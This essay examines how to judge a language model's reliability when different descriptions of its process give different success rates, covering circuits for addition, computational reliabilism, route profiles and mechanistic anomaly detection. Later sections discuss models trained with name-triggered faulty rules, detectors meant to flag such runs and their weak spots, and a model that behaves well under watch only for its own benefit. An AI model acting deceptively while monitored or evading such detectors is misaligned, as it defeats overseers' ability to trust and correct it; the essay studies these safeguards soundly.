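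Almost nobody denies that only types have success rates. If someone accepts a verdict only when every admissible description supports it, they deny that a verdict requires one relevant type. If they choose the type by their purpose, by the system's behaviour or by its history and checks, they deny that the algorithm determines it. Different descriptions also don't always give different types, as a simple example shows.

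### One sum and several verdicts

Suppose a model is asked for 36+59 and answers 95, and a user will rely on a process only if it is right at least 90 per cent of the time. The figures here are invented. The model correctly answers 85 per cent of a broad set of questions. Of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, it correctly answers all 5,500 that need no carry from the ones column and 4,000 of the 4,500 that do.

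| Type | Success rate | Verdict at 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| This model's answers | 85% | Unreliable |
| Its additions | 95% | Reliable |
| Its additions with a carry | 89% | Unreliable |

The run belongs to all three types, so no experiment could show that one of them is wrong.

Now suppose two researchers find different circuits for addition. Both circuits send sums with a carry along one path and all other sums along another, but they place these paths in different attention heads. Write $D(x)$ for the path that a description $D$ assigns to an input $x$. The description then puts a run on $x$ in the same type as every input $y$ with the same path, and the run's success rate is

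$$R_D(x) = \frac{\text{number of inputs } y \text{ with } D(y)=D(x) \text{ that the model gets right}}{\text{number of inputs } y \text{ with } D(y)=D(x)}$$

Both circuits group 36+59 with the same 4,500 sums, so both give 89 per cent. The researchers can't both be right about the heads, but the user doesn't need to know which of them is wrong.

A third researcher thinks that every sum takes the same path. She agrees with the others about all 10,000 outputs, but her description gives 36+59 a rate of 95 per cent. Testing the same sums again wouldn't help, because everyone already knows the answers, but an intervention might. If switching off the supposed carry path ruins sums with a carry and leaves the others intact, she is probably wrong. Anyone who thinks the algorithm determines the type needs this experiment to reach a verdict. The user doesn't need it, because she can see that 36+59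 needs a carry and that the model is worse at such sums, whether or not they take a separate path.

Descriptions can also agree on every tested input but disagree about new ones. Suppose two accounts agree on how the model gets the last digit and that all its mistakes on two-digit sums occur there. In the first account, the model then adds the remaining columns one by one. In the second, it estimates the total to within 2.5 per cent, then picks the number nearest the estimate that has the right last digit. Two two-digit numbers add up to at most 198, so the estimate is always within 5 of the total and the two accounts predict the same answers.

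For 412+385, however, the estimate could be off by almost 20. If all errors up to that size are equally likely, the model will get 797 only about a quarter of the time, and will otherwise give answers such as 787 or 807. If it adds column by column, it should get 797 every time, because this sum has no carries. Testing the model on twenty sums of this kind would show which method it uses.

Two descriptions therefore lead to different verdicts only if they group the cases differently and the resulting rates fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Another test can help us choose between them if they predict different outputs or different effects of an intervention. If both are true and differ only in how detailed they are, as in the table, we need some other way to choose.

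### Requiring every description to agree

One cautious policy is not to choose. The user calls a run reliable only if its rate reaches the threshold under every admissible description, and unreliable only if it falls short under every one. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of admissible descriptions, the run is reliable when

$$\min_{D \in \mathcal{A}} R_D(x) \geq 0.9$$

With the three types in the table, the user gets no verdict if she needs 90 per cent. She would get "reliable" if she needed only 80 per cent, and "unreliable" if she needed 97 per cent.

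Dutant and Olsson remark that a reliabilist could accept several types, provided all were reliable or all unreliable. This suggests a policy of requiring all analyses of a model's reasoning to agree. The policy is stricter than Mahale's filability rule, which requires only a large enough majority to agree, and it suits decisions in which wrongly trusting an answer would do serious harm.

The difficulty is deciding which types are "admissible". If the user admits types as narrow as a single run, she can never call a run with a right answer unreliable, and if she admits types as broad as "anything a computer has ever produced", she will hardly ever call a run reliable. Deciding how narrow and how broad a type may be raises much of the generality problem again.

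The set of admissible descriptions could also be enormous. A user who admitted every algorithm that Sutter and colleagues' flexible alignment maps can fit to a network would rarely get a verdict. A new description can remove a verdict but never create one, so a company that looked for fewer descriptions would get more verdicts about its model. The user therefore has to know how thoroughly anyone has searched for other descriptions.

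### Letting the purpose choose the grain

A company that wants a model for all kinds of questions should use the 85 per cent figure, while someone about to rely on the answer to 36+59 should use the 89 per cent figure, since she knows that this sum needs a carry. The two figures are compatible because they cover different ranges of cases.

Méloux and colleagues consider a similar attitude to explanations. After finding thousands of explanations for one tiny network, they ask whether having so many matters if each one lets people predict and control what the network does. They point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical experimental predictions, so an engineer can use either to calculate where a pendulum will be.

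The comparison with mechanics is reassuring only when the two descriptions make identical predictions. Researchers usually know only that two descriptions of a network agree on the inputs and interventions they have tried. The two accounts of addition seemed equivalent until someone thought of 412+385, for which they make different predictions.

A company might also choose a convenient purpose after seeing the table, presenting addition as its original interest and advertising the 95 per cent result. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* would require the company to state the task, the conditions and what would count as failure before looking at the results. Its interests would then determine which claim it tests, but not whether the claim is true.

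This works well for someone deciding whether to check a sum. It is less satisfying as an account of justified belief, because two people with different purposes might believe the same answer on the same evidence, and we would have to say that only one of them was justified. It also doesn't help with descriptions at the same level of detail, such as two feature dictionaries trained identically except for the random seed.

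### Relying on behaviour and external checks

We could instead ignore the algorithm and ask how well the system performs. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defend a version of this approach for computer simulations, which have too many steps for anyone to follow. Their view, computational reliabilism, is that a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning most of its results are trustworthy.

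Durán and Formanek look for evidence of reliability outside the computation. Researchers can verify that a program solves its equations correctly and validate its results against measurements. They can also draw on expert judgement, the record of similar methods, and robustness, which is agreement between models built in different ways. Durán and Formanek cite two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one representing individual people and the other representing whole populations linked by travel. The simulations closely agreed on when the epidemic would peak, although the second predicted infections in 5 to 10 per cent more of the population. The agreement is some evidence that the predicted timing doesn't depend on how either model was built.

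Durán and Formanek also expect researchers to have reasons for trusting the checks, which ordinary process reliabilism doesn't require. But they judge the simulation as a whole. That makes sense for a program with one task, but for a language model the process would be "this model's answers", the broadest type in the table. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines computational reliabilism for a process used for a given task, which could narrow the type to "its additions", though someone still has to decide whether sums with a carry are a separate task.

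In *Beyond transparency*, Durán extends the view to machine learning and argues that high accuracy isn't enough. In 2016, two computer scientists trained a network to tell criminals from other people by their faces. Its AUROC was 0.954, which means that if we pick one criminal and one non-criminal at random, the network will give the criminal the higher score 95.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

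Durán argues that the researchers still weren't justified in believing that anyone was a criminal on this basis. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the researchers' categories had no support from the relevant sciences. He therefore treats an algorithm's fit with established knowledge and its acceptance by other experts as evidence that it is reliable. He also warns that an algorithm may be reliable in one place but not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which advised on cancer treatment, succeeded in the American market, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs came close to local clinicians' diagnoses.

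External evidence was enough to discredit the face classifier, but internal evidence might have too. Durán acknowledges that someone could use methods for explaining a classifier's decisions to argue that it had ignored whatever was scientifically relevant in the photographs.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, want researchers to start from behaviour, and criticise attempts to find beliefs, desires and intentions inside language models. Suppose a probe shows that a model represents a statement as true. The model might believe the statement or merely accept it for the purposes of the conversation. Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by what happens when the evidence or the practical stakes change, so researchers can't tell them apart by looking at one internal state in a fixed setting.

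They propose studying how models behave as researchers vary the training, prompt, available tools and preceding conversation. The tests should be severe, meaning that a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail them. Two existing results show that such studies don't always require looking inside a model. Earlier research on hallucination, which they use as an example, found that invented answers read measurably more like stories, so an unusually story-like answer deserves extra checking. In another experiment, models' stated views and choices shifted after they had debated a question or read about it, so a success rate measured in fresh conversations might not hold in long ones.

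A set of sums like 412+385 severely tests the claim that a model adds column by column, because a model that estimated the total would usually get such sums wrong. The test uses only the model's answers. But comparing two accounts of the process suggests that larger sums will be a problem, while the answers to two-digit sums do not.

Friedman and Duede want to keep internal methods but have behaviour guide them, as it did in research on electric fish. Scientists had been applying electrical signals to the whole fish. When they watched the fish hunt, they learned that prey produce much narrower signals, and by applying these they discovered a mechanism for filtering signals. Friedman and Duede admit that we can't necessarily infer from a model's behaviour in one context how it will behave in another. They regard the resulting slow progress as appropriate caution, but it doesn't help a user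 with an unfamiliar question.

### Choosing the type by its history and checks

*Grounding Without Corrective Control* proposes sorting runs by how a system gets and checks its information. The system includes the model and any documents, tools, automatic checkers and human reviewers that can affect the answer. A route profile records which of these are active and which can correct which others. A run that answers a medical question might then have the type "answering from these records with this check" instead of "answering medical questions".

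We can derive predictions from such types. For example, searching clinical guidelines should help a model with questions whose answers are in the guidelines, but not with questions about a patient's present condition, which require a measurement. If searching helped equally with both, there would be little reason to distinguish the two kinds of run.

Another important part of the profile is whether a checker makes the same mistakes as the model. Of the 4,500 sums with a carry, the model gets 500 wrong, so its success rate is about 89 per cent. Suppose a checker corrects every mistake it notices and never spoils a right answer. If it misses a tenth of the mistakes, 50 remain and the success rate rises to about 99 per cent. A second copy of the same model might miss 95 per cent of them, leaving 475 mistakes and a success rate still about 89 per cent. We can calculate these rates from how often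 the checker misses the model's mistakes, without knowing how the model adds.

The paper presents this as a possible solution to the generality problem, because researchers can describe the routes before they know how well the system performs. It accepts that a careful reliabilist might choose the same types anyway, and that the proposal fails if these descriptions don't help predict new cases or choose improvements. The paper has tested its comparison of models only on simulated data, and it acknowledges that this can't show the proposal works for real systems.

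A route profile is also fairly coarse. It distinguishes a sum the model did with a calculator from one it did without, but two sums done without tools have the same profile, even if only one of them needs a carry.

### Detecting an unusual process without describing it

Mechanistic anomaly detection uses evidence from inside the model to check only whether an answer arose in the usual way, which doesn't require a description of the process. Its supporters agree that the process matters, but think we can tell whether two runs used the same algorithm without describing it.

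The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which describes a diamond in a vault and an AI system that is excellent at predicting what the vault's cameras will show. The system might predict the same picture of the diamond either because the diamond will still be there or because someone will tamper with the cameras. The proposal is to find what accounts for the prediction when nobody tampers with the cameras, and then check whether it also accounts for the prediction in a new case.

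Current detectors use cruder measures of similarity. A typical one records the model's activations on a set of trusted runs, and calculates their average $\mu$ and their covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how they vary together. It then gives a new run with activations $h$ the score

$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}$$

This is called the Mahalanobis distance. Suppose two activations usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are one standard deviation above average in a run, the distance is about 1.0. If one is a standard deviation above average and the other a standard deviation below, the distance is about 4.5, although neither value is unusual by itself.

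In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose tested detectors on models with two known ways of answering. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob. In the original version of this set-up, according to EleutherAI's *mad research update*, Bob is sometimes right, but he always uses the same fallible method.

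The trusted runs were easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test runs were hard questions with other names of both kinds, so a good detector had to flag the Bob-like runs without flagging Alice-like ones merely for being harder. Here are some of the AUROC scores, averaged over many detectors, with the best score in brackets:

| Task | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.93 (1.00) |
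| Multiplication | 0.89 (1.00) | 0.92 (1.00) |
| City populations | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |

The best scores overstate how well the method would work in practice, because a user wouldn't know in advance which detector or layer would do best. In the population questions, the right answer for Alice also changed unintentionally, from always "true" in the trusted runs to never "true" in the test runs. Even so, no detector worked well across all the models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the method may be useful when little is at stake, but needs to improve before anyone uses it in high-stakes settings.

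On some questions, the correct method and the faulty rule give the same answer, so the answer can't show which one the model used. Averaged over tasks, one detector scored 0.93 on these questions with Mistral, compared with 0.96 on questions where the answers differed. With Llama, it scored 0.81 when the answers matched and 0.77 when they differed. The detector had access to the test runs but not their labels. The activations evidently contained information about the type of process that was missing from the answers.

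It is less clear that the detector recognised the faulty rule itself. The models had to register which kind of name was in the prompt to choose a method, and a detector might respond to that instead. Johnston and colleagues used many names because detectors in an earlier version could succeed by detecting whether the prompt contained "Alice". The change usually made detection harder.

#### What counts as the same process

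A detector of unusual reasons doesn't have to identify whether the model adds by rotation or from a lookup table, but it needs a standard for when two runs count as having the same reasons. People set that standard partly by choosing the trusted runs. If some of those runs already used a faulty rule, the detector will treat the rule as normal. A model that behaved well in all the trusted runs only because it expected to benefit could later behave badly for the same reason, and the detector should not flag it.

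Whoever chooses the activations, the distance measure and the cut-off also decides how much two runs can differ before they count as different processes. "Close enough to the trusted runs" is therefore itself a process type, and its breadth depends on those choices. A low cut-off might make a detector flag any sum larger than those in the trusted runs, even though the model adds it in the usual way. If the cut-off is high, the detector might miss a model's switch from calculating to guessing.

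The Alignment Research Center hopes to replace such choices with a mathematical definition. Filan (2023) interviews Mark Xu, one of its researchers, about its attempt to formalise heuristic reasoning as a step towards defining a mechanistic anomaly. They treat the connection between anomalies and bad behaviour as a separate core problem. Whether a process is unusual does not determine whether it is reliable.

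Even an imperfect detector could help a user reach a verdict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of a model's next 1,000 runs will use a faulty rule, and that a detector flags 90 per cent of these and 10 per cent of the others. If the user sets aside every flagged run, she keeps 860, of which only 5 used the faulty rule, so the faulty share falls from 5 per cent to 0.6 per cent. However, 95 of the 140 runs she sets aside will not have used the faulty rule. She can also apply the trusted runs' success rate to the rest only if the questions are similar enough in other ways.

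### What internal evidence adds to a success rate

Evidence about a model's internal computation is mainly useful for cases that nobody has tested. It can suggest which of them the model will handle as it handled the tested ones, and where its usual method should fail. It doesn't change results already measured, so a model that got 4,000 of 4,500 sums right keeps that score whatever researchers discover about its circuits.

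For example, Wang and colleagues used the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small to predict that repeating both names would cause errors, and the model's answers confirmed this. The success rate on ordinary prompts had not revealed this weakness, so the circuit was useful mainly for suggesting which prompts to test.

Internal evidence can also show which other questions a known failure is likely to affect. Feucht and colleagues traced many of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong months to the conversion step rather than the addition. Someone who saw only the wrong answers might have stopped trusting the model with ordinary sums. Johnston and colleagues' detectors sorted new runs by method, even when both methods gave the same answer. If such a detector really tracks the method, a user could apply it to a run with a right answer and learn that the model may fail on a similar question where the methods give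 different answers.

None of these results required a canonical description. The indirect-object circuit was incomplete, Feucht and colleagues described the same step at two levels of detail, and the detectors worked without any description of an algorithm.

The predictions did require a way to group an untested case with the right tested ones. A wrong description can lead to the wrong grouping. For example, a researcher who thinks the model adds column by column will group 412+385 with the two-digit sums that need no carry, and expect the model to get it right. If the sum falls in a different group under another description that fits the evidence equally well, she should report both predictions and test the model on the sum before anyone relies on its answer.
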